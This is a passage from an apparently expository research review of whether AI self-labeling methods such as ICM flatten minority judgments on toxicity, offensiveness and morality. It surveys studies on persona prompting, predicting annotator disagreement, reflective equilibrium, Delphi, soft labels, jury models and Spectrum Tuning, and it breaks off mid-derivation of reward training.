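Other research suggests that assistants reproduce this spread poorly. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared 3,200 people with four language models that answered as members of 16 demographic groups. They collected 100 human answers and 100 answers from each model for each question and group. The models' answers were less varied by nearly every measure. When the team sorted free-form answers into five categories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three. For example, when asked what it is like to be non-binary, models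 often described people ignoring their pronouns, while human participants gave more varied accounts of pronouns and identity.

Raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, didn't solve the problem because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers varied in meaning as much as the human answers did.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame the basic training objective, which they argue rewards a model for producing the most likely text. Hu and colleagues instead blame later reinforcement learning. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because all four models had received some training as chat assistants. The models also date from 2023, and newer ones may give more varied answers. But ICM with one label per question would remove that variety from the examples even if the base model reproduced it perfectly.

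### Naming groups for toxicity and offensiveness

Survey answers and preferred conversational styles differ from judgments of toxicity or humor. News articles about a Pew survey may report a country's answer to a question, but few people have written about how Brazilians would judge a particular joke. The closest evidence comes from persona prompting, which names a group in the prompt but doesn't search for coherent labels.

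Occhipinti and colleagues added a demographic profile to the prompts of the 23 models described earlier and checked whether the models' ratings moved closer to that group's. The profile helped ten of the 11 base models, and on average it helped for every group. Among the 12 assistants, it helped five, made little difference to two and hurt five. The worst effects were on ratings of offensiveness. A profile of a Black annotator moved the assistants' ratings further from those of real Black annotators, lowering the similarity score by 0.074, and a profile of a Black woman lowered the score by 0.087.

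The assistants mostly exaggerated the differences between groups. The table shows how much higher one group's average offensiveness rating was than another's, calculated from the published shifts. Ratings run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25.

| Difference in average rating | Real annotators | Base models | Assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
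| Asian minus White | +0.015 | +0.039 | +0.036 |
| Women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |

Real women and men gave almost the same ratings, but the assistants judged comments more harshly when given a woman's profile. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret such shifts as stereotypes about who takes offense.

When given profiles, base models came very close to the real gap between Black and White annotators on offensiveness, which is encouraging for ICM because it uses a base model to choose labels. They did worse on politeness. Black annotators rated emails as slightly more polite than White annotators did, but the base models showed the opposite difference. Without a profile, the base models rated comments as too offensive. Most profiles lowered these ratings, so much of the improvement on offensiveness also came from moving closer to people in general.

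The assistant is also a weak point in Mahbub and colleagues' method, because it is still given the group's name and makes the final predictions after a base model has produced the labels. Good examples might counteract the assistant's stereotypes, as the Republican results on OvertonBench suggest, but nobody appears to have tested this on offensiveness.

### When a model's estimate is better than a person's

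Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, make the strongest case for using models to estimate a group's judgment. They asked models and people what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic. They compared each estimate with how at least 50 members of that group had already judged the comment themselves. A single estimate from a model was more accurate than one from a person, even a person in the same group. It was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct labels from group members.

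This is a statistical advantage, and it doesn't require the model to understand the group better than its members do. A single member gives an honest "toxic" or "not toxic", but one person's verdict is a very noisy estimate of a percentage. The expected squared error of an average of n such labels is

p(1 − p) / n

where p is the share of the group that finds the comment toxic. A model's estimate varies little from one attempt to the next, so its error consists mostly of bias. It beats the average of n people when its squared bias and remaining variation add up to less than this formula gives.

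Matching three to five labels is still a modest standard on a divided comment. If 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, the formula gives a typical error of 28 percentage points with three labels and 22 with five. An error of that size could easily make the majority look like a minority. The error would be much smaller on comments that nearly everyone judges the same way.

Asking for a percentage does avoid one problem with ICM's prompt. An answer of 60% shows that a substantial minority disagrees, which a label of "True" on a claim about the majority would hide. But like a soft label, a percentage doesn't identify who disagrees.

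Amin and colleagues also found that people still did better than models on a test that separated sensitivity to a particular group from general skill at judging comments. They expect models to be less reliable for rare groups and for narrow combinations of traits, because the training text contains less about them or describes them through stereotypes. Developers who want to recover minority views will often need the views of these groups.

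Letting a model reason before answering may not help. Amin and colleagues found that models' built-in reasoning could make their estimates worse, because the models drifted into applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting how people would react. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that structured reasoning generally helped. Their model first estimated how a broad population would judge a text, then reasoned about whether a particular annotator's background would change that judgment. For one text about a historically sensitive subject, it correctly predicted that most people would find the text inoffensive but a Japanese annotator would object.

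The wording of a persona can also matter. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common types of persona prompt. A prompt may address the model as a member of a demographic group, describe a member in the third person or stage an interview, and it may state the group directly or suggest it with a name such as "Ms. Garcia". Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that names often brought GPT-4's answers closer to what Black men and women had written about themselves. When prompts stated the group directly, models' answers to questions about identity and politics sometimes resembled outsiders' imitations of the group more than its members' own words. This effect didn't appear in toxicity and similar labeling tasks, where personas hardly changed the answers. ICM would therefore need tests with several wordings, because one might recover a group's view while another produces a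 stereotype.

### Groups or individuals?

Persona prompts look much less useful for predicting one person's labels. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 147,000 labels for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Some versions received each annotator's age, gender, race and education, while others received only an arbitrary ID number.

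Demographic information improved predictions for annotators the model had already seen, but each annotator's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identification number made no substantial difference. Demographics helped mainly with annotators who had a unique combination of traits, because that combination also identified them individually. The model trained with demographics had learned how particular people label text, but little about how their backgrounds affect their judgments.

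For new annotators, neither kind of information noticeably improved on the text alone. An identification number can't help with an annotator the model hasn't seen, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned a general connection between background and judgment.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues partly explain why this work seems to conflict with more favorable results for groups. Individual quirks hide any small improvement that demographics bring to a prediction about one person. Averaging over n people shrinks the error from independent quirks in proportion to 1/n, so the improvement becomes visible. When they prompted models with demographic profiles, accuracy on individuals rose only from 58.7% to 58.9%, but the squared error on group averages fell from 0.263 to 0.230.

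The error on the average of all annotators fell even more, from 0.191 to 0.132, although that average doesn't depend on which annotator the prompt describes. Part of the drop may come simply from the model varying its answers. A model that sees only the text will tend to give every annotator the same "yes" or "no", so its predicted average will be near 0% or 100%. Different profiles produce a mixture of answers and a more moderate average, which can be closer to the truth even if the model assigns the answers to the wrong people.

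Persona prompts can therefore give a developer some help in estimating how a named group judges a comment on average. The developer would need another way to represent a camp whose members come from many demographic groups, such as a description of the camp's standard or labels from its members. Orlikowski and colleagues found that a model trained with annotators' identities also predicted the spread of labels on disputed texts better than one trained on the text alone, but only because those annotators had labeled other texts.

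## When is a single label the right answer?

A forum moderator has to remove the Fox News tweet or leave it up, however the annotators split. Even if a model could predict every group's judgment, the moderator would still have to choose which one to act on. There are good arguments for giving such a comment a single label, but most of them don't favor the majority's label in particular, and they give even less support to a label chosen because it fits a model's other labels.

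### The case for one label

A platform that moderates tweets has to decide what to do with each one. It can add a milder option, such as hiding a tweet behind a warning, but it still has to decide which tweets get warnings.

This argument supports making one decision, but that decision doesn't have to follow the majority label. Suppose that leaving the tweet up does two units of harm to each person who finds it offensive, while removing it does one unit of harm to each of the others. If 40 people in 100 object, leaving it up does 80 units of harm and removing it does 60, so the moderator should remove it even though most people don't mind it. With these harms, removal is right whenever more than a third of people object. A moderator can apply that rule to a soft label of 40% but not to the label "not offensive". The need for one decision is therefore a poor reason to discard the disagreement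 from the training data.

Fairness to the people who post is a stronger argument. If a platform tried to respect the 60–40 split by removing each such joke with 40% probability, two users who posted the same joke would be treated differently 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A single standard lets people know what they may post and lets them cite similar cases when they appeal. This is probably the best argument for coherent labels, because ICM tends to reject labels that treat similar comments differently. But the strict standard can be applied as consistently as the lenient one, and so can an unjust standard, such as removing every joke about Christians and keeping every joke about Muslims.

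Some minority labels also aren't worth keeping. Some DICES raters, for example, had misunderstood the task. Prejudice is harder to filter out, because an annotator who marks a wedding announcement as offensive because both partners are men may be sincere, careful and consistent. A developer can have good reason to exclude that judgment because it rests on prejudice, and that reason would still hold if most annotators shared the judgment.

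When a question has a right answer and people judge it independently, a majority vote can filter out mistakes. If each of five annotators is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. By the same theorem, if a common prejudice leaves each annotator right only 40% of the time, the majority is even less accurate, at 32%.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, use a similar contrast to criticize AI systems that output moral judgments. In a well-known contest, the average of many people's guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because no measurement can check the answer to a moral question. They also point out that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views, which a model trained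 on crowd judgments could learn.

Majority rule can also be defended without assuming there is a right answer. It gives everyone's judgment equal weight and, on any single two-way question, overrules as few people as possible. This makes it a reasonable way to settle a dispute even if the majority is wrong. How reasonable depends on who gets to vote and whether the losers have a chance of winning next time.

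### The case against

Suppose 100 people vote on 100 tweets, and each vote splits 60 to 40. If the sides change from tweet to tweet, the average person loses 40 votes. If the same two camps face each other every time, the 40 people in the smaller camp lose all 100 votes and the other 60 lose none. Either way, the majority overrules 4,000 individual votes, but people accept losing a vote partly because they may win the next one, and the smaller camp never will. This is a realistic concern because disagreement about offensiveness partly follows consistent patterns.

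The people a remark targets may also understand it better than others do. They may recognize a harmless-looking phrase as one that strangers have shouted at them. A majority vote will rarely reflect this knowledge. If 2% of annotators belong to the targeted group, about 90% of randomly drawn five-person panels will include no one from that group, and fewer than one panel in 10,000 will have a majority from it.

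This gives developers a good reason to ask the targets what a phrase means and what tends to follow it, but a weaker reason to let them decide what the platform removes. Members of a targeted group disagree with each other, and if targets had the final say, a church could have any mockery of its doctrine taken down.

A majority of annotators also lacks the mandate of an electoral majority, whose authority comes from letting the people it will govern argue beforehand, vote and try again later. A developer chooses the annotators, and the people who wrote a model's training text didn't know that their writing would count as a vote. Talat and colleagues describe deriving moral rules from existing judgments as "populism without democracy". In their view, people must be able to contest moral judgments because societies revise their ethics through debate and dissent, as they did with slavery and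 with attitudes toward LGBTQ+ people. Some laws, such as the European Union's data-protection law, also give people a right to challenge automated decisions that affect them. But a label is hard to contest when the only reason given for it is that most annotators chose it, and harder still when the reason is that it fits the other labels.

A platform could answer that it doesn't need a mandate from annotators because it has the right to set rules for its own site. That may well be true, but then the label's authority comes from those rules, which the annotators or the model only apply.

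### Does consistency justify a moral label?

Coherence might justify a single label even though a vote does not. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed that people justify their moral views by adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree, a state he called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this method is dominant in moral and political philosophy.

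Suppose someone considers the Fox News tweet harmless but objects to the joke about throwing a referee off a bridge. She tries the principle that jokes about violence are harmless if nobody could take them literally. The referee joke would then be harmless too, so she must either give up her objection or change the principle, perhaps by limiting it to jokes about companies. The narrow version of the method only makes her initial opinions consistent. In the wide version, which Rawls favored, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant knowledge from fields such as psychology.

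*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* presents reflective equilibrium as a philosophical description of where coherence optimization might end up. ICM differs from the wide version in several ways:

| | Wide reflective equilibrium | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Judgments made under good conditions | A few random labels |
| What can change | Judgments, principles and background theories | Labels |
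| What supports a judgment | Arguments, principles and theories | Its probability given the other labels |
| A judgment that fits badly | May overturn the principle | Usually changes to fit |

The absence of explicit principles may matter least, since Rawls in one place defines reflective equilibrium as agreement among judgments at all levels of generality. The starting point matters more. Rawls starts only from considered judgments, made by someone who is well informed, isn't upset and has nothing to gain from the answer. The philosopher Catherine Elgin adds that some initial commitments must be credible on their own, because people can also make their views coherent by ignoring whatever doesn't fit.

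ICM's random labels have no such credibility. Pretraining doesn't apply Rawls's conditions, so the base model's expectations come partly from what people wrote when they were angry, ignorant or trying to sell something. This weakens a possible defense of ICM, that those expectations are credible because they come from human writing.

The two methods also treat awkward cases differently. A philosopher may abandon an attractive theory because it gives a monstrous answer in one case. When ICM has labeled a thousand comments, it is usually easier to make the labels consistent by relabeling the awkward comment than by changing many of the others. The search therefore tends to overwrite the labels of the cases that could show that a standard is wrong.

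Circularity is another problem. Norman Daniels, who developed wide reflective equilibrium, required background theories to draw support from judgments other than the ones they are meant to justify. In ICM, the labels support one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* notes that philosophers have debated whether such mutual support is legitimate. The paper's sequential score avoids it, but a consistently prejudiced person's labels would still score well.

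Philosophers have raised a similar objection to human reflection. Richard Brandt argued that firmly believing something at the outset is no evidence that it is credible, so the views a person ends up with might be a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give the extreme example of someone whose considered judgment is that random killing is morally required, and who could make her other views fit it.

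Defenders such as T. M. Scanlon reply that justification comes from examining one's judgments against the alternatives. Scanlon also accepts that someone can do this conscientiously and still not be justified in the result. Scanlon's reply doesn't help ICM, which compares probabilities without weighing arguments for or against a standard. Its consistency shows that a label fits a pattern the model recognizes, but that pattern may be unjust.

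Even a proper reflective equilibrium might not yield a single answer. Rawls accepted that one person could reach different equilibria depending on where she starts and how her reflection proceeds, much as ICM can return either camp's labels from different random starts. If two people reach conflicting views and neither can find fault with the other's reasoning, Scanlon would say both views may be equally justified. A single moral label would then leave out a justified view.

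Rawls's later work suggests a way to justify one public rule despite such differences. He described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religious and moral outlooks accept the same political principles for their own reasons. Lenient readers might accept a rule that protects obvious metaphors because they see no harm in such language, and strict readers might accept it because they want people to be free to attack the press. A developer would have to ask both groups whether they accept the rule, since a model's internal consistency can't show this.

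### The dispute over Delphi

Researchers argued over many of these questions after the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe training the model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, the collection of crowdsourced judgments that Alizadeh and colleagues later used to test ICM. Delphi labeled "killing a bear" wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The project drew on Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments about cases and look for the patterns they share.

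The public demonstration received more than four million queries. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts, and that a disclaimer appeared on the website within days. About three weeks after the release, Talat and colleagues published the first version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021).

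Talat and colleagues mainly argue that a system that outputs "it's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its makers intend. Conflicting judgments are expected in a description of what people think, but they can't all be right in a moral guide, so the diversity that Jiang and colleagues counted as a strength would make the ideal model contradict itself. Talat and colleagues also object that the data mix morality with other things. For example, Delphi output "It's bad" for drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy, although the danger is medical.

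In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues say their aim is strictly descriptive and that moral prescriptions would require further arguments. They also say the method is useful whatever morality turns out to be, since refining common sense may lead toward objective moral truths if there are any, and can still produce a consistent picture of what many people believe if morality is a human construct.

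Neither half of this defense works well for contested cases. Refining common sense won't remove a prejudice that nearly everyone shares, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. And when people disagree, a consistent account of their shared beliefs has to leave out the disagreement.

Matching people's verdicts doesn't show that a model has learned a moral principle either. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) discusses Delphi's judgment that running over one person to save four is more acceptable than running over four to save one. A utilitarian would probably agree, and so would a deontologist, who believes some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. But the deontologist would call both acts wrong, while the utilitarian would accept running over one person to save four.

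*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) makes narrower claims than the earlier paper, whose revised version said that Delphi predicts the "correct" judgment 92.8% of the time. The 2025 paper describes this figure as agreement with crowdworkers' labels, and adds that these workers were mostly educated, white Americans. It also states that Delphi doesn't complete the process of reflective equilibrium and isn't ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions.

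They still defend learning from examples, partly because it reduces the role of the researchers' own values. To correct shared prejudices, they add principles from outside the crowd. One version, Delphi-Hybrid, breaks a query into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on them. It combines these with verdicts from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules, such as "do not kill", and searches for the judgment that best resolves the contradictions. This raised accuracy on deliberately provocative queries by 3.7% and lowered it on the Norm Bank by 2.0%.

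Delphi-Hybrid is closer to reflective equilibrium than ICM, because a principle can override a pattern in the crowd's judgments. But someone had to choose the ten rules, which brings back some of the discretion that learning from examples was supposed to reduce. The gain on provocative queries suggests that adding rules can be worthwhile despite this, at least for questions like genocide, where few people dispute the rules.

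The descriptive defense is weaker still for self-labeling. Delphi's labels at least summarize the views of an identifiable crowd, and researchers could check them by polling similar people. ICM's labels don't summarize the views of any particular population. They often match the Norm Bank's answers, but a developer can't infer from this whose view a label represents on a new, contested item. A platform that removes comments because of their labels is also using those labels to make decisions, not only to describe opinion.

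Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that follow human guidelines without making moral judgments, much as a seat belt protects people without understanding ethics. This is sensible where a rule is easy to apply. But unlike a seat belt, a moderation system also has to handle cases where the rule is hard to apply, such as whether "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)" is a threat.

The two sides later came closer together. Jiang and Talat (2023) gave a joint talk about the dispute that December, titled *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality*. In her slides, Jiang compares wearing a blue shirt, which nobody minds, with lying to protect a friend's feelings, which one person condemns as dishonest and another praises as kind. Averaging the judgments makes both acts "neutral". She concludes that current techniques "wash out variation" and turns to value pluralism,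 the view that several valid values can conflict with no way to reconcile them.

### Humor, toxicity, offensiveness and morality

A single label can record whether a reply was meant as a joke, which usually has a correct answer because the writer either meant it that way or didn't, even if readers can't tell. There may be no correct answer to whether the joke is funny, beyond who laughs. A single label for funniness can still help a comedian choose material for one audience, but it is then a prediction about that audience, and someone outside it who doesn't laugh isn't mistaken.

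A single label is easiest to justify for toxicity, because a platform can define what the word means on its site. A policy might ban threats against named organizations even when the writer marks them as metaphors. Under that policy, the Fox News tweet has a correct label, and annotators can apply that label even if they disagree with the policy. The dispute is then about how the policy is written, and the people it affects can see and challenge the wording.

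However, unguided self-labeling may miss a meaning that a developer has stipulated, just as ICM missed the preference for poems about the sun. The developer would at least have to put the policy in the prompt and check the model's labels against cases that people had decided using that policy.

"Offensive" can mean that a comment offends people or that they have good reason to take offense. In the first sense, the natural answer is the proportion of a named population that is offended, and "not offensive" is inaccurate when 40% are. The second sense requires a judgment about reasons. One answer may be better than another, but counting offended people won't determine which.

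That judgment is close to a moral one, and philosophers disagree about whether moral judgments can be correct. Moral realists hold that some are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On that view, there may well be a single right label, but the majority can be wrong about it. Relativists hold that moral truth depends on the standards of a person or society, so a label has to specify whose standards it applies.

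The theory most favorable to majority labels is a relativism that defines right and wrong by what most of a society accepts. But under this theory, the first people to condemn slavery in a society that accepted it were mistaken by definition. The theory also requires a poll of that society, which neither a handful of annotators nor a model's training text can replace.

These differences matter little when every camp gives the same answer. Nearly everyone would say it is wrong to feed expired meat to a neighbor's dog, so realists, relativists and developers can all use the label "wrong" in that case.

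## How could minority views be kept in the labels and through training?

A moderator may have to act on one verdict, but the labels used to reach it can still record that, say, 40% of people disagree. Most ways of keeping that record require human judgments, which self-labeling was meant to avoid.

| Option | What it can preserve | What people must supply | Tried with ICM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels from the model's probabilities | The split on each item | Labels to check the proportions | No |
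| Several label sets | Whole standards | A few labels to identify each standard | Only with the group named in the prompt |
| Models of annotators or juries | Each known annotator's judgments | Many labels per annotator | No |
| Training for the spread of answers | Proportions in the model's answers | Large collections of varied answers | No |
| Changes to reward training | Proportions in the assistant's replies | Labels that record the split | No |

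"No" means that nobody appears to have published the combination. Those options are still proposals for ICM, although researchers have tested most of them in other settings.

### Soft labels from the model's probabilities

ICM already computes a probability for each label, so soft labels would cost only one more pass through the data. After the search, the developer hides one comment's label, has the base model predict it from all the others, and saves the probability instead of the verdict. If the soft label is 40% offensive, a classifier's training loss is

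−0.4 ln q − 0.6 ln(1 − q)

where q is the probability it gives to "offensive". This loss is lowest at q = 0.4. With the single label "not offensive", the loss would keep falling until q reached 0.

But the saved probability may not measure how people split. In the earlier example of two camps and 100 comments, 52% of people would give each comment camp A's label. If the search settles on A's labels, the model gives each one a probability of 80%, because it is now predicting a member of camp A. If the search settles on B's labels, the model gives each one 90%. These probabilities measure how closely a camp's members follow their own standard, not how many people hold that standard.

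An ideal model would give the correct 52% before it saw any labels, but real base models label poorly without examples. The developer could instead draw many complete lists of labels in proportion to their probability, as the Gibbs sampler in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* is designed to do, and average them.

A model can also be rightly confident about which answer most people give. Mahbub and colleagues report that ICM's examples reduced the assistant's calibration error on international survey questions from 0.195 to 0.155, so its confidence came closer to its accuracy in matching each country's most common answer. If a model is 100% sure that most people find the Fox News tweet inoffensive, it is perfectly calibrated, but using that 100% as a soft label would erase the 40% who object.

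A third label, such as "contested", would avoid the need for exact proportions. Canavan and colleagues used one in a benchmark method, marking political opinions in the prompt as "indeterminate", but they already knew which items were opinions. If ICM searched over three labels without that knowledge, it might mark every comment "contested", since identical labels are very easy to predict.

### Can models predict how people will split?

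Soft labels are useful only if the model can identify which texts people disagree about. The most thorough test of this is *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025). It compared chat-trained models of 8 to 671 billion parameters with human annotators on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies.

The results depended heavily on how they asked the model. They either had it state what percentage of annotators would choose a label, or sampled its answer ten times and counted how often it chose each label. Stated percentages matched the annotators' split more closely in 98% of comparisons on divided texts. Sampling was usually better at identifying the majority label, so developers who choose a method for its accuracy could get poor soft labels.

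Ni and colleagues tested whether models can identify the texts that divide annotators. They correlated the variance that models predicted, p(1 − p), with the variance among annotators. Here p is the share who choose a label, so variance is highest when people split evenly. The best correlation from a prompted model was 0.46 on hate speech and 0.23 on chatbot preferences. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions accounted for about 21% and 5% of the variation in disagreement.

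They also selected texts on which at least a third of the annotators, and at least two, had chosen the minority label. The table shows the average error in the predicted percentage on these texts, using the best result from any model and prompt. For comparison, it includes small models that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of texts, each with several human labels.

| Divided texts | Best prompted model | Best small model trained on human labels |
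|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 17.0 points | 24.6 points |
| Chatbot preferences | 18.0 points | 9.4 points |
| Positive emotion | 17.8 points | 14.8 points |
| Negative emotion | 15.9 points | 15.3 points |
| Ambiguous emotion | 15.6 points | 13.8 points |

These errors are large given the narrow range of correct answers. Every text in this set split between 33–67 and 67–33, so a program that always answered 50% would be wrong by at most 16.7 points. On three of the five tasks, even the best prompted model had a larger average error than that. The comparison is a little unfair, because the program would do badly on ordinary texts and the models were not told that every text was divisive. But a model that produces soft labels has to recognize divisive texts without being told.

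More reasoning did not reliably improve predictions. Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step usually helped, but models trained to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as math, did worse on texts that divided annotators. In a sample of 40 texts where the two kinds of model made different predictions, the reasoning models mostly focused on the annotation guidelines and made predictions as if everyone would apply them the same way. Larger models were generally better, but size helped more with predicting the majority label than the split.

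Other evidence is mixed. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research in which the spread of models' labels matched human disagreement only partly and differed from model to model. For emotions, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. For finer rating scales, *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports that relatively little research predicts disagreement from the text.

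*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 models label texts from 14 studies and found that the models disagreed with one another much more on texts that had also divided human coders. A developer could therefore use disagreement between models to decide which comments to send to people. This is safer than assuming the models split the same way people do, because two models can disagree about an ambiguous comment without their labels reflecting the views of either group of people.

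None of these results settles the question for ICM. Ni and colleagues tested chat-trained models, whereas ICM uses a base model's probabilities. Canavan and colleagues used base models, but found the scores overconfident on political opinions. For now, a model's soft label is a guess, and developers should check it against a sample of comments that each have many human labels.

### Keeping several label sets

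Instead of putting a number on each comment, a developer could keep two or more complete label sets, each following one standard. This preserves information that soft labels lose, namely which judgments go together. Mahbub and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring set for each group they named. A developer looking for unknown camps would keep the others too:

1. Run ICM from many random starts without naming a group.
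2. Merge label sets that are nearly identical.
3. Ask some people to label comments on which the remaining sets differ.
4. Discard any set that resembles nobody's judgments, and estimate how many people each of the others represents.

In the two-camp example, five searches would probably be enough to find both views. But how often the searches find each view doesn't measure how many people hold it, because that depends on the random starting labels and on how consistent each camp is. The camps' sizes therefore have to be estimated from labels given by people. In this example, five labels from a person would place them in the right camp about 96% of the time. A sample of 100 people, or 500 labels in all, would estimate the camps' sizes to within about ten percentage points. Real camps overlap more, so a real project would need more labels.

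If the base model leans strongly toward one standard, every search may return the same labels. The developer could then take a few labels from someone who disagrees, hold them fixed, and search again. Mahbub and colleagues held human answers fixed in this way to correct their labels for particular countries. In the two-camp example, fixing five of the eight starting labels to B's view would lead every search to B. But the developer has to find a dissenter first, and the search will fill in the rest of that person's standard from the model's predictions, which may reflect a stereotype.

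Once several sets of labels exist, using them need not take many resources. On the international survey questions, Mahbub and colleagues found that putting 20 or 30 examples with ICM's labels in an assistant's prompt worked at least as well as using the same number with real labels. A developer could store a short list of examples for each standard and switch between them, so that the assistant could adopt a requested view or give one answer under each standard.

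Averaging the sets would undo much of the benefit. If a strict set and a lenient set get equal weight, every contested comment becomes "50% offensive", however many people hold each view. Taking a vote among the sets would again reduce each comment to a single label.

### Predicting each annotator or a chosen jury

Annotator models are trained on people's labels instead of the language model's. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani et al., 2021) describes an early example, which predicts each annotator's label separately. The developer can see the predicted split and who is on each side, and can still take a majority vote.

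In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and colleagues let the developer choose whose views count by specifying the makeup of a jury. The model predicts how each juror would label a comment, and the system combines the predictions. For the Fox News tweet, a jury of three lenient members and two strict ones would return "not offensive", and a jury of two lenient members and three strict ones would return "offensive".

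A jury protects a minority view only if the developer gives that view enough seats or reports how the jurors split. Suppose jurors are drawn at random from a population in which 40% find the tweet offensive. A five-person jury will have an "offensive" majority 32% of the time, and an 11-person jury only 25% of the time. As a representative jury gets larger, its majority vote becomes more likely to match the majority view in the population. Using a jury does make its composition a visible decision that other people can challenge.

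The LeWiDi-2025 results and the study by Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that these models depend on past labels from each annotator. A jury model can therefore represent the annotators it has learned from much better than it can represent a group from which it has no labels.

Some developers use several language models as the jury, which requires no annotators. Extra models add less than extra people would if the models make the same mistakes. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth

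n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With 32 judges and a correlation of 0.3, that is 32/10.3, or about three. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points to evidence that correlated errors do leave such panels with a small effective number of votes. A panel of models that share a lenient default would agree on leniency for the same reason.

To model each annotator, a developer could in principle keep the few labels that person has given fixed and use ICM to infer the rest. But at four to six hours per search, running one for each of the 123 raters in DICES would take roughly 500 to 740 hours. The search would also make each person's views look more consistent than they really are.

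### Training a model to reproduce the spread

Even with varied labels, ordinary training may teach a model to give only the most likely answer. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, trained models on the variation itself. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including surveys, individual preferences, poems and random numbers. A training example built from offensiveness ratings would work like this:

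1. Describe the task, for example "one person's ratings of how offensive these comments are".
2. List several comments with that person's ratings, in random order.
3. Train the base model to predict the ratings, but not the description or the comments.
4. Repeat with other people and other tasks, going through the data once.

When the model predicts a person's first rating, it has no information about that person, so it does best by matching how ratings vary across people. For later ratings, it can use the earlier ones to infer that person's standard. The same training therefore encourages the model to match the spread of opinion and to adopt one person's view when it has evidence of that view.

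The team tested three models on seven new datasets, most of them collections of human answers. They measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The average was 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning, 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the ordinary chat versions. Across 21 comparisons with the base models, Spectrum Tuning did better in ten, equally well in ten and worse in one.

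The gain over base models is modest, but the new models were also easier to use. Base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, so the researchers had to rescale the probabilities. Spectrum Tuning raised that share to above 90%. The large gap between the new models and the chat models may be partly due to how it was measured. Sorensen and colleagues read the probabilities directly, and Ni and colleagues found that chat models do much better when they state a percentage.

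Spectrum Tuning improved the calibration of predictions about individuals more than their accuracy. Given up to 21 of a person's earlier answers to the World Values Survey, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model predicted the next answer correctly 42.6% of the time after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 42.1% for the base version and 40.4% for the chat version. The chat version's predictions were far too confident, with a calibration error of 0.223, compared with 0.015 for the base version and 0.006 after Spectrum Tuning.

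Chat training may not destroy the information permanently. When the researchers applied their method to chat models instead of base models, the average divergence was again 0.069. The method may have restored information that chat training had suppressed, or the models may have learned the spread from the new data.

The method needs a lot of that data. With 3,900 training sequences instead of 38,800, the divergence was 0.086, no better than the base models'. The tuned models also did worse than chat versions on general tests and often ignored precise instructions such as a word limit. None of the seven tests of spread measured toxicity, offensiveness or humor.

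ICM usually produces a single label set, which would be poor training data for Spectrum Tuning because it contains no variation between people. A developer could instead produce several label sets, treat each as one person's answers, and repeat each in proportion to how many people hold that view. The proportions would still have to come from people.

### Why good labels are not enough

Even with perfect labels, reinforcement learning can produce an assistant that almost always gives the majority's answer. For example, if 60% of annotators prefer the reply to the moderator that leaves the Fox News tweet up, 40% prefer the reply that removes it, and the developer keeps every label, the trained assistant could still leave the tweet up almost every time.

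Developers usually train the reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns preferences into scores. If the lenient reply has score r₁ and the strict reply has score r₂, the predicted share of people who prefer the lenient one is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

This equals 60% when the gap r₁ − r₂ is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, so a reward model with that gap has recorded the disagreement correctly.

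The assistant next learns to earn high scores. To stop it from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the assistant's probabilities have moved away from those of the starting model. The best solution to this problem has a known form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β)

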